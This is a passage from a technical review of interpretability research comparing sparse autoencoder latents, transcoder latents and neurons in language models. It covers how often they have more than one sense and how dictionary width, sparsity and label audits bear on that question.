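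The main comparison used 150 units per method from the residual stream of Pythia-70M. In the early layers, latents scored well above the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions from principal and independent component analysis. But by layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the latents were barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues point out that later units may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 didn't see. When they scored the labels only on random fragments, all the scores fell, but latents remained ahead, mainly in the early layers.

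None of those baselines is a neuron in the sense used here. For the MLP layers, where the comparison does involve neurons, Cunningham and colleagues report that many latents scored better than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score.

Bricken and colleagues also ran an automated comparison, using Claude and examples from the whole activation range. Claude predicted activations significantly better from labels for latents than from labels for neurons. It also used the labels to judge which output tokens a unit would promote, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing.

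But their automated scores and human ratings gave opposite results for a control. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model, its latents had a higher median automated score than the real model's latents, but Jermyn rated the real model's latents higher. Many of the control latents were tied to a single token, as in Heap and colleagues' randomized models. Single-token latents could also explain part of any advantage that latents have over neurons in automated scores.

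### Why an interpretable unit can have two senses

Cunningham and colleagues list five latents with their labels and scores. The highest-scoring latent, at 0.57, has a label that mentions the number 5 and also, at moderate to low activation, personal names and some nouns. This label appears to describe two senses, and the score reflects how well it describes them. Another latent, labelled as actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11. It may well have a single sense that GPT-4 failed to identify.

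A human rater can also give a high score to a unit with two senses. Under Jermyn's rubric, a rater who noticed that a unit responds to both lock-handling code and "on the other hand" could be fully confident in that description and find that it fits every activating token. If it also fitted the promoted tokens, the unit would score 11 even with no points for specificity, well above the level that Bricken and colleagues call quite interpretable.

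A rater who sees only the strongest examples may not notice a second meaning. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors inspected 30 random latents from each dictionary, using the top 20 examples for each latent. They expected that they had called some polysemantic latents interpretable and had missed the pattern in some abstract ones.

The ratings in *Sparse Feature Circuits* show that a unit with one sense can seem obscure, because raters often looked for a topic and overlooked grammar. A latent for plural nouns might have examples about elections, football and cooking, which share no topic.

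The wording of the question also matters. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), blinded raters judged whether explanations fitted the strongest examples for 150 latents from one model and 192 from another. The raters for *Jumping Ahead* (2024) saw examples from the full range of activations and judged whether each latent was "mostly monosemantic", which is closer to this report's question. They found three SAE designs about equally good. But a latent can be "mostly monosemantic" and still have a second sense. One sense accounts for 80% of the lock latent's activating texts, so a careful rater could reasonably answer yes.

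### SAE latents and transcoder latents

The first blind comparison of transcoders with SAEs found little difference. For *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) took 50 random latents of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and rated each one after looking at the texts that activated it most strongly. They checked which latents were which only after rating all 100.

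| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The difference in the top row is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be due to chance. The interpretable latents differed more clearly in how many seemed to fire on a single token whatever the context, with 16 among the SAE latents and six among the transcoder latents. The other 22 SAE latents and 35 transcoder latents had a pattern that depended on context. Single-token latents are easy to recognize, but their labels may give only one meaning of an ambiguous word.

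*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* found a larger advantage with automated scores. Delphi produced the labels and scores, using texts from across the activation range for both. The averages below cover about 500 latents per dictionary, and each dictionary had 32 latents active at a time.

| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder |
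|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% | 86.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 77.2% | 85.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

The extra linear path in a skip transcoder accounts for little of this advantage, because an ordinary transcoder for Pythia-160M scored 78.7% on detection and 85.4% on fuzzing. The advantage was smallest in Gemma, the largest model, at about 4 points on both tests. It may shrink further in larger models, although the four models also differ in design and training data.

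The two studies may disagree because they covered different activation ranges. Accuracy fell as activations got weaker for both kinds of dictionary, but it fell more slowly for transcoders. The gap is therefore wider among weak activations, which Dunefsky and colleagues didn't show to their raters. The later paper concludes that transcoder latents probably represent more monosemantic concepts across their whole range. But transcoders could also get this result by firing less often on unrelated text, even if their latents have just as many clear second senses.

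The studies also used different SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on the MLP block's input, so the SAE and transcoder latents detected patterns in the same vectors. The later comparison used SAEs trained on the block's output. Some of the transcoders' advantage in the table may therefore come from reading the block's input rather than from predicting its output. Repeating the later comparison with an additional SAE trained on the block's input would settle this.

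### The odd-one-out test

A low label score can mean that a latent has no clear pattern, or just that the explainer wrote a bad label. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove this ambiguity by doing without the label. They also argue that a person can understand what a latent responds to without being able to put it into a short phrase. Their test works as follows:

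1. Divide the texts that activate a latent into ten equal groups by activation strength, and pick one group at random.
2. Draw four texts of 32 tokens each from that group, with the activating tokens highlighted.
3. Add an intruder, which is a text that activates other latents but not this one. Highlight a similar number of random tokens in it.
4. Ask a person or a judge model which of the five texts doesn't belong.

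The latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the ten groups. Guessing would give 20%.

A latent with two senses can do well on this test. Suppose that half of the texts in every group contain sense A and half contain sense B, and that the judge recognizes both patterns but doesn't know in advance which ones belong to the latent. The four activating texts all have the same sense with probability 1/8, and the intruder is then obvious. They split two and two with probability 3/8. The judge sees two matching pairs and one text left over, so the intruder is obvious again. With probability 1/2 they split three and one, which leaves two texts that don't match anything, and the judge has to guess between them. The expected score is

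$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 1+\tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}=75\%$$

The same reasoning gives the expected score for latents with more senses, if all of them are equally common:

| Number of senses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 100% | 75% | 56% | 46% | 40% |

A latent with exactly two senses has the lowest expected score, 75%, when the senses are equally common. The expected score is 78% if the split is 80 to 20 and 91% if it is 95 to 5. Paulo and Belrose sort latents into five bands of interpretability, and a score of 75% falls in the second highest.

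They took the test themselves on 56 latents from four layers of SmolLM2-135M, usually with 10 to 20 questions per latent. Their average accuracy was 65%, or 78% for the most strongly activating texts. Accuracy was above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less accurate than the human raters but largely agreed with them about which latents were clear (correlation 0.84). Detection scores correlated much less with the human results (0.50).

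An average of 65% can't be converted into a number of senses. A perfect judge would get that average if every latent had between two and three equally common senses, but a judge would also get it if just over half of the latents had one obvious sense and the rest were pure noise. Individual scores don't reliably show how many senses a latent has either. With 15 questions, a latent with two equally common senses has about a 24% chance of scoring above 80%.

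The test is more likely to miss a second sense when the senses activate the latent at different strengths, because all four activating texts come from the same group. For the lock latent, the top eight groups contain only lock code and the bottom two contain only "on the other hand". Every set of four texts would match, and the latent would score 100%.

Paulo and Belrose ran a second version that can catch this. All five texts activate the latent, but one comes from a different part of the activation range. The lock latent would be easy to catch, since a text with "on the other hand" stands out among four pieces of lock code, or vice versa.

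The real latents behaved differently. Llama 3.1 70B found one weakly activating text among four of the strongest 51% of the time, but it found one strong text among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Both versions should be fairly easy if weak activations usually had a clear sense of their own. The results fit better if the weak texts often have little in common, so that one of them looks like the odd one out instead of the strong one. These are averages, so some latents could still resemble the lock latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of their latents can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

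They tested only SAE latents, so the results can't show whether these do better than neurons or transcoder latents. The same method could compare all three. Testing neurons would be especially useful, because it would show whether their low scores come from the neurons themselves or from the difficulty of labelling them.

### The case for neurons

Many researchers moved to latents because they believed neurons were too polysemantic to use. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies of circuits (the sets of units that produce a behavior) made neurons look worse than they are. Those studies compared latents with coordinates of the MLP block's output, each of which sums contributions from many neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE latents.

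Neurons have other advantages over latents. They are part of the model, whereas a dictionary only approximates the model's activations and leaves an error that nobody can interpret. Using neurons also avoids training a new dictionary each time the model changes. Latents can be polysemantic too, which Arora and colleagues attribute partly to how dictionaries divide concepts between latents.

Labels for neurons have improved as well. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a small model trained for the task. For each neuron, the pipeline generated 20 candidate labels and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. The labels scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics.

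Arora and colleagues used these labels to study how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for capitals. Weakening or strengthening five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. A single neuron, whose label mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals, could change the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

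This is good evidence that neurons are useful for tracing computations, but weak evidence that each has only one sense. A neuron that responds to both state capitals and Korean text would seem to have one sense in this experiment, because none of the questions contains Korean. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons for their labels. Searching the labels for Austin would miss one neuron in the group that promotes the answer "Austin", because its description is about words ending in "un". The comparison with a human expert doesn't rule out omissions either, since an expert writing one description can leave out the same sense as the model. PRISM's labels also fitted GPT-2 XL neurons better than latents, although its method suits neurons better.

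Neurons can be easier to describe than they are in most models. *Sparse Transformer* tests a model in which only the most active neurons in each layer contribute to the output. GPT-4o mini labelled 100 random neurons per model from the examples that activated them most strongly, then used each label to separate 10 texts that activated the neuron from 10 that did not. Its accuracy was between 0.57 and 0.67 for ordinary models and 0.87 for the sparse one. The researchers also inspected 20 of the sparse model's neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

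Bricken and colleagues had tried something similar but gave up because they found polysemantic neurons even in models where neurons usually fired alone. The two findings may be compatible, because the newer test favors strongly activating texts, so a neuron with a weaker second sense could still score well. Sparsity probably doesn't explain the whole difference between neurons and latents in ordinary models. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* reports that latents score much better even when researchers count only the most active neurons in a layer.

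### How large the advantage of latents is

In Bricken and colleagues' ratings, the median latent scored 12 points higher than the median neuron on a 14-point scale. The gap is probably much smaller in most models, because these ratings come from one rater and a one-layer model whose neurons fire on nearly half of all tokens. The 20-point gap between random neurons and latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is a better guide to the latents' advantage, though it also comes from a very small model and may be inflated by the inclusion of coordinates that aren't MLP neurons. A random latent is probably noticeably easier to interpret than a random neuron, but often still hard to interpret.

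The evidence for this advantage is strongest at medium and high activations, which dominate the human ratings. At low activations, where most of a latent's activating tokens may fall, SAE latents become much less consistent, and it isn't clear how far ahead of neurons they remain. Transcoder latents lose less accuracy at these low activations, which raters see least, so their advantage over SAE latents is largest there.

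## How dictionary width and sparsity change the senses of a latent

Latents are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but how many senses they have also depends on the dictionary's width and L0, which researchers choose when they train it. Combining concepts sometimes gives a dictionary a lower training loss than keeping them apart.

Most of the evidence on how width and sparsity change a latent's senses comes from toy models. Researchers choose a set of directions, treat each one as a concept, and create artificial activations by adding the directions of the concepts present. They then train an SAE on these activations and check whether each latent matches one concept. With a real language model, nobody knows the true concepts, so the evidence is less direct. The toy models assume that language models represent concepts as directions.

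### Splitting

In a wider dictionary, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, in a dictionary with 16k latents for layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024, *A is for Absorption*) found one latent that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on those starting with an uppercase "L". To count such splits, they trained simple classifiers to recognize a first letter from one latent, then from two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

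Splitting a latent can separate two senses that a narrower dictionary combined. But splitting can also lower the multi-sense rate without changing any latent that has several senses. Suppose 30 of a dictionary's 100 latents have several senses. If each of the other 70 splits in two and those 30 stay the same, the multi-sense rate falls from 30% to 18% (30 of 170).

### Absorption

The word "short" starts with S, so an ideal dictionary would activate two latents on it, one for the word and one for the first letter. But if the direction of the "short" latent also includes some of the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" latent can stay off, and the reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this absorption.

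In a toy model with four concepts and four latents, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the latent for the general concept stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present, and the direction of the latent for the specific concept became a combination of the two concepts' directions.

The "short" example comes from a real dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" latent 1085 fires instead. Latent 1085's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter, switching off latent 1085 had a far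 larger effect than switching off any other. After they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

Absorption mixes concepts in a latent's direction but doesn't usually give the latent a second sense. Latent 1085 fires only on forms of the word "short", so the label "the word 'short'" covers everything that activates it. The general latent's label, "words that start with S", is misleading because it includes words on which the latent doesn't fire. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries.

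### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption requires a latent for each concept. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied dictionaries with too few latents. They trained a single-latent SAE on two concepts and varied how often the second occurred with the first.

| How the second concept occurs | What the latent's direction contains |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | The first concept only |
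| Only when the first is present | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| More often when the first is present | The first, plus some of the second if the sparsity penalty is weak |
| Less often when the first is present | The first, minus some of the second |

They call this mixing "hedging". Hedging lowers the reconstruction error because roughly reconstructing both concepts can be better on average than perfectly reconstructing one. A strong sparsity penalty prevents hedging in the third case, since a latent that included the second concept would also fire when that concept occurred alone. An SAE with two latents learned the two correlated concepts separately.

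To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from that concept. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. They also trained a copy without the extra latents for comparison.

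In one case, researchers added a single latent to a dictionary of width 8,192 for Gemma-2-2B. The new latent responded to links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often found in such links.

Hedging fell sharply as dictionaries widened from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero. Part of this fall may come from how hedging was measured, which was by adding 64 latents and averaging over all the old ones. Adding 64 latents enlarges the narrowest dictionary by 50%, but the widest by only 0.1%. In the widest dictionary, most of the old latents probably have nothing to do with the new ones. The result is therefore good evidence that very narrow dictionaries hedge a lot, but weaker evidence about how many mixed latents remain in wide ones.

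Reducing absorption can make hedging worse. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the input on its own. This discourages gaps in the general latents, but the smallest groups are effectively very narrow dictionaries, so they hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso improved several benchmark scores for a dictionary of width 32,768 by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss, but they don't expect one set of weights to remove both problems for every concept.

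### When too few latents can be active

A dictionary can have a latent for every concept and still mix concepts together if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with 50 correlated concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the concepts correctly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed concepts. With an L0 of 18, some latents did, but many were correct.

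The reason is clearest with two concepts, $i$ and $j$, that are both present at strength 1. Suppose the latent for $i$ fires and the limit on active latents keeps the latent for $j$ off. The reconstruction leaves out $j$ completely, for an error of 1. If the direction of latent $i$ tilts slightly toward $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, the error becomes

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}\approx 1-2\varepsilon$$

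On other inputs, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller than $2\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. So a slight tilt lowers the average error, and training moves away from the correct latents even when it starts from them.

In the toy model with 50 concepts, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary with exactly the right latents and the same L0 limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often judge dictionaries by their error at a given L0, which here would lead them to choose the wrong one. Lowering the L0 later in training repaired an SAE that had started with an L0 that was too high, but raising it didn't fully repair one that had started with an L0 that was too low.

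Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 for real models from the similarity between latents' directions. Latents that share part of a concept point in more similar directions, so the average similarity should be lowest when latents mix little. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this suggests an L0 of about 200 to 250, whereas most public dictionaries have an L0 below 100. Classifiers that use only a few latents also worked best near the suggested values. But the similarity sometimes barely changes over a wide range of L0, so they recommend it more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum.

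The earlier results on first letters seem to suggest the opposite. In *A is for Absorption*, the latents that best detected first letters came from dictionaries with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B, and 50 to 100 in the second half. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and the reverse in those with a high L0. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar trade-off on large synthetic datasets.

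A second sense lowers precision because the latent fires on texts outside its main concept. So a low L0 seems to give latents fewer extra senses, at least for first letters, even if their directions contain more concepts. This is possible because a latent's threshold can stop it from firing on concepts that make up only a small part of its direction. Studying directions alone therefore can't establish how many kinds of text activate a latent.

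### Measuring how mixed a dictionary is

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define a measure of mixing for cases where the true concepts are known. For a dictionary with $m$ latents, whose directions are $\hat v_i$, and true concepts with directions $v_\ell$, it is

$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(\hat v_i,v_\ell)\right)$$

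A latent that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to $P$. A latent that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each, so it adds 0.5 before averaging.

Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1. They occur together on 10% of inputs, B occurs alone on 4%, and neither occurs on the rest. Only one latent can be active at a time, and each latent uses the same direction to detect a concept and to reconstruct it.

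With one latent for A and one for B, the dictionary reconstructs B perfectly when B occurs alone. When both occur, the dictionary has to leave one out, which gives an error of 1. The average error is therefore 0.10.

If the dictionary instead has a latent for A+B and a latent for A, it perfectly reconstructs inputs that contain both concepts. When B occurs alone, the mixed latent fires half as strongly and produces half of A and half of B, for an error of 0.5. The average error falls to $0.04\times 0.5=0.02$. Now 4 of every 14 inputs that activate the mixed latent, or 29%, contain B alone.

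| Latents | Average error | $P$ | Share of the mixed latent's activations on B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| A+B, A | 0.02 | 0.25 | 29% |
| A+B, B | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| A+B, A, B | 0 | 0.17 | 0% |

In the second row, the latent for A never fires because A never occurs alone, so the dictionary effectively has one latent for two concepts, as in hedging. Adding a third latent for B, or replacing the unused latent with one for B, removes the remaining error. This produces absorption, because the latent for B stays off whenever A is present and the mixed latent represents both concepts.

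Widening the dictionary from two latents to three lowers $P$ from 0.25 to 0.17. The mixed latent still points in exactly the same direction, but it now fires only on inputs that contain both concepts, so a reader would probably see only one sense in it.

### What it costs to keep concepts separate

The title of Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello's paper borrows two terms from information theory, "rate" for the L0 and "distortion" for the reconstruction error. Their main theorem says that, within a given set of possible dictionaries, a stricter limit on $P$ cannot reduce the lowest L0 that achieves a given error, or the lowest error at a given L0. This is because a stricter limit can only remove dictionaries from the set, so the best one left can't be better than the best one before. The theorem needs no assumptions about the concepts, but it allows for separating them without any increase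 in L0 or error.

To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The concepts have perpendicular directions.
- The SAE has no learned offsets (the $b$ terms in its equations).
- Monosemantic latents use the same direction for detection and reconstruction.
- Each latent reconstructs whole concepts and never a fraction of one.

Every concept is also either fully present or absent. A monosemantic dictionary then has to spend one active latent on each concept that is present, or leave it out for an error of 1. This gives

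$$\text{L0}+\text{error}=\text{average number of concepts present}$$

In the example, the average number of concepts is $2\times 0.10+0.04=0.24$. A monosemantic dictionary with no error therefore needs an L0 of 0.24, while the dictionary with latents for A+B and B needs only 0.14. (The assumption about whole concepts would raise the error in the table's second row from 0.02 to 0.04.)

They also work out exactly when mixing is worthwhile for a dictionary with two latents and three concepts. Suppose the best monosemantic dictionary represents concepts $j$ and $k$, and both latents can be active. Replacing the latent for $j$ with one for $i$ and $j$ together lowers the error exactly when

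$$p_{ij}+p_{ijk}>p_j+p_{jk}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that exactly those concepts are present. In words, $j$ has to occur with $i$ more often than without it.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that concepts mix because of how often they occur together, whether or not they are correlated. In *Feature Hedging*, however, an SAE learned only the first of two independent concepts. The second assumption, that the SAE has no offsets, may explain the disagreement. The SAE in *Feature Hedging* stored the average amount of the second concept in its offset, so its latent didn't need to include any.

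The disagreement probably matters little for most concepts in text. If $i$ and $j$ are independent, the condition above holds only when $i$ is present on more than half of all inputs. A rarer concept meets the condition only if it is correlated with $j$.

### Testing existing metrics

Nobody can calculate $P$ for a public dictionary, so Mencattini and colleagues tested whether existing metrics match what their theorem predicts for $P$. They compared pairs of dictionaries in which one had a lower L0 or a lower error and was no worse on the other measure. They interpret the theorem to mean that this dictionary should be the more polysemantic one. For some of the nine metrics, the table shows the percentage of pairs ranked in the opposite order. Ranking at random would give 50%.

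| Metric | TopK dictionaries for Gemma | ReLU dictionaries for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Label scores from a judge model | 89% | 99% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Classifiers that use a few latents | 35% | 71% |

Label scores, the most expensive metric, did worst on both kinds of dictionary. No metric did well.

This is only weak evidence against label scores, because the theorem is about the best possible dictionary within each limit, while the test compares individual trained dictionaries. Among well-trained dictionaries of the same width, a lower L0 normally comes with a higher error. A dictionary with both lower L0 and lower error than another is therefore likely to be wider or better trained. If its extra width also made its latents purer, a metric that detected this would fail the test. Mencattini and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient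 for a good metric, but even a good metric might fail because of these differences in width.

### Mixtures and unrelated senses

All of these mechanisms combine concepts that tend to occur together, and such concepts are often related. In the example, A could be oven temperatures and B could be cooking. The mixed latent in the table's second row would then fire on all texts about cooking, so "cooking" would describe it completely. The label "oven temperatures" would miss 29% of the latent's activating texts because it would describe the latent's one sense too narrowly, not because the latent would have a second sense.

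A latent's direction can contain several concepts even when the latent has one sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) breaks latents down by training a second SAE on the latent directions of the first. *A is for Absorption* mentions one example, in which a latent for Einstein breaks down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A reader would still say that the latent has one sense, because every text that activates it is about Einstein.

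The lock latent is different, because lock-handling code and the phrase "on the other hand" rarely occur together. The reconstruction loss gives no reason to combine them. Suppose two perpendicular concepts never occur together and have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$. A single latent whose squared cosine with A is $c$, and with B is $1-c$, has an average error (without offsets) of

$$p_A(1-c)+p_B\,c$$

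This is a straight line in $c$, so the lowest error comes from a latent that represents only the more common concept. If the two concepts are equally common, every mixture gives the same error. Offsets make a positive mixture less favorable, as in the last row of the hedging table, where the latent's direction contained a negative amount of the second concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". The negative amount would make the latent fire less on texts about Harry Potter, so it wouldn't give the latent a second sense.

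$P$ doesn't separate the two cases either. The lock latent fires half as strongly on its second sense. If the two senses have perpendicular directions, the latent's squared cosine with the stronger one is 0.8, so it contributes 0.2 to $P$. The cooking latent contributes 0.5, so it counts as more mixed by this measure, even though it has only one sense and the lock latent has two unrelated ones.

Concepts can also occur together without being related in meaning. For instance, copyright notices and social media links both appear at the bottom of web pages. A latent that combined them and also fired on either one alone might well seem to have two senses. Hedging could therefore produce some undocumented second senses, but it doesn't explain latents like the lock latent, which would need another cause, such as overlap between the directions of unrelated concepts.

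### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024), Bussmann and Leask compared eight dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the most similar direction in a smaller one. If the cosine similarity was above 0.7, they treated the latent as a version of something the smaller dictionary already represented. Otherwise they called it novel. Overall, about 35% of the latents in the larger dictionaries were novel.

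They tested this distinction by adding latents one at a time from the dictionary of width 1,536 to the dictionary of width 768. Of the 657 novel latents, 628 lowered the reconstruction error. Of the 879 similar ones, 598 raised it, because the smaller dictionary already represented most of what they did. A single latent for weekdays in the smallest dictionary corresponded to separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the dictionary of width 49,152.

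A wider dictionary therefore adds both new concepts and finer versions of old ones, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also separates mixtures. If the smaller dictionary has a latent for A+B and the larger one has separate latents for A and B, each separate latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the mixture. That is just above the threshold, so both would count as similar to it, as latents for Monday and Tuesday might.

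*CE-Bench* (2025) gives more favorable evidence. Its predicted interpretability scores rose with width across 15 dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 4k, 16k or 65k latents. The paper takes this as evidence that dictionaries need enough latents to resolve polysemanticity. But these scores, like other interpretability scores, don't measure how often latents have more than one sense.

### Latents that fire together

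Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found that pairs of latents in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B fired on the same token steadily less often as the dictionaries got wider. Much of this drop would happen even if latents fired independently. The number of active latents per token levelled off at about 30 in GPT-2 Small, so in a dictionary 64 times as wide, two independent latents would fire together about 4,000 times less often. But pairs that fired together more often than expected by chance also became less common with width, and groups of latents that often fired together got smaller.

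One such group of latents, in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with 16k latents, fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One latent fires on all of these phrases, while others specialize in phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". "Many of" activates both the "some of" and "all of" latents, but the "some of" latent more strongly, while for "almost all of" the "all of" latent is stronger.

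In these groups, several latents together represent one meaning, which is almost the reverse of one latent having several meanings. Clarke and colleagues found that the latents were largely interpretable individually. Their labels can still be too narrow. For example, "some of" leaves out "almost all of", but one phrase about quantities would cover both. The fall in co-occurrence suggests that latents in wider dictionaries are more independent, but the number of latents with unrelated senses could stay the same.

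### Dense latents

Some latents fire on a large share of all tokens, and making the dictionary wider doesn't necessarily remove them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of a dictionary's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new dictionary on what remained. It had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new dictionary had dense latents again. The results were similar for widths of 16,384 and 32,768. They suggest that dense latents represent something in the model and aren't just a side effect of training the dictionary.

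Many dense latents have a fairly simple role that is hard to see in the texts that activate them. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others make the model more or less likely to produce words with a particular first letter. A label based on the topics of the strongest examples could miss these roles.

The senses of some dense latents are harder to count. In layer 12, one pair of latents with nearly opposite directions seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues tested several such pairs by strengthening one latent or the other while the model continued a text. A judge model then decided which latent's examples the continuation resembled. It rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came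 from other texts.

These latents may represent whichever topic is currently active, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they represent a general property that is hard to describe. A reader could say that such a latent has one abstract sense, or that it has a different sense in almost every text. Either way, a label that names casinos would leave out most of what activates the latent.

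### Whether wider dictionaries have fewer mixed latents

The share of latents that mix co-occurring concepts probably falls as a very narrow dictionary gets wider. Toy models predict this, and the hedging measurements support it, even allowing for their bias. There is much less evidence beyond about 16k latents, and the share of GPT-2 latents that failed to distinguish a word's meanings was no lower at 128k than at 32k.

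In a wider dictionary, the number of mixed latents could rise even if their share falls. If 30% of the latents in a 16k dictionary were mixed, and 20% of those in a 65k dictionary, the number would go from about 4,900 to about 13,100. Someone who looks up a random latent would be less likely to get a mixed one in the wider dictionary, but there would be more mixed latents to find and relabel.

Researchers also often widen a dictionary without letting many more latents be active. Bussmann and Leask's dictionaries differ in width by a factor of 128, but their L0 only rises from 35 to 44. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model of 50 concepts, a dictionary with 25 latents needed an L0 of about 7.6, and one with 50 latents needed 11. If real models behave similarly, widening a dictionary at a constant L0 reduces the mixing caused by having too few latents but worsens the mixing caused by too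 low an L0. Comparisons at a constant L0 could then underestimate how much extra width can reduce mixing.

Synthetic data would allow a direct test, because researchers could calculate $P$ for each width and check which concepts activate each latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses 35 dictionaries trained on data with 16,384 known concepts. Their L0 varies from 15 to 45, but all have a width of 4,096. Repeating this at several widths, with a suitable L0 for each, would show whether the mixed latents disappear or just become a smaller share of the dictionary.

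## Human and experimental audits of stored labels

The number of senses a latent has depends partly on its dictionary. Finding out whether its label leaves one out requires comparing the label with what the latent responds to. Several research groups have done this by reading examples or running experiments. Most were looking for bad labels in general, so their failure rates include many errors unrelated to second senses.

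A label can misdescribe a unit in four ways. Suppose a latent fires on lock-handling code in any programming language. The label "lock handling in Python" is too narrow, "programming" is too broad, and "financial news" is wrong. If the latent also fires on the phrase "on the other hand", then "lock handling in code" is missing a sense. Only a missing sense counts toward the omission rate. When a sense is missing, unlike when a label is just too narrow, no short phrase could cover everything that activates the unit.

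### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons

In an early audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, which OpenAI released in 2023. They randomly sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only about 0.6% of the model's neurons have labels that score this high, so the audit covered only GPT-4's highest-scoring labels.

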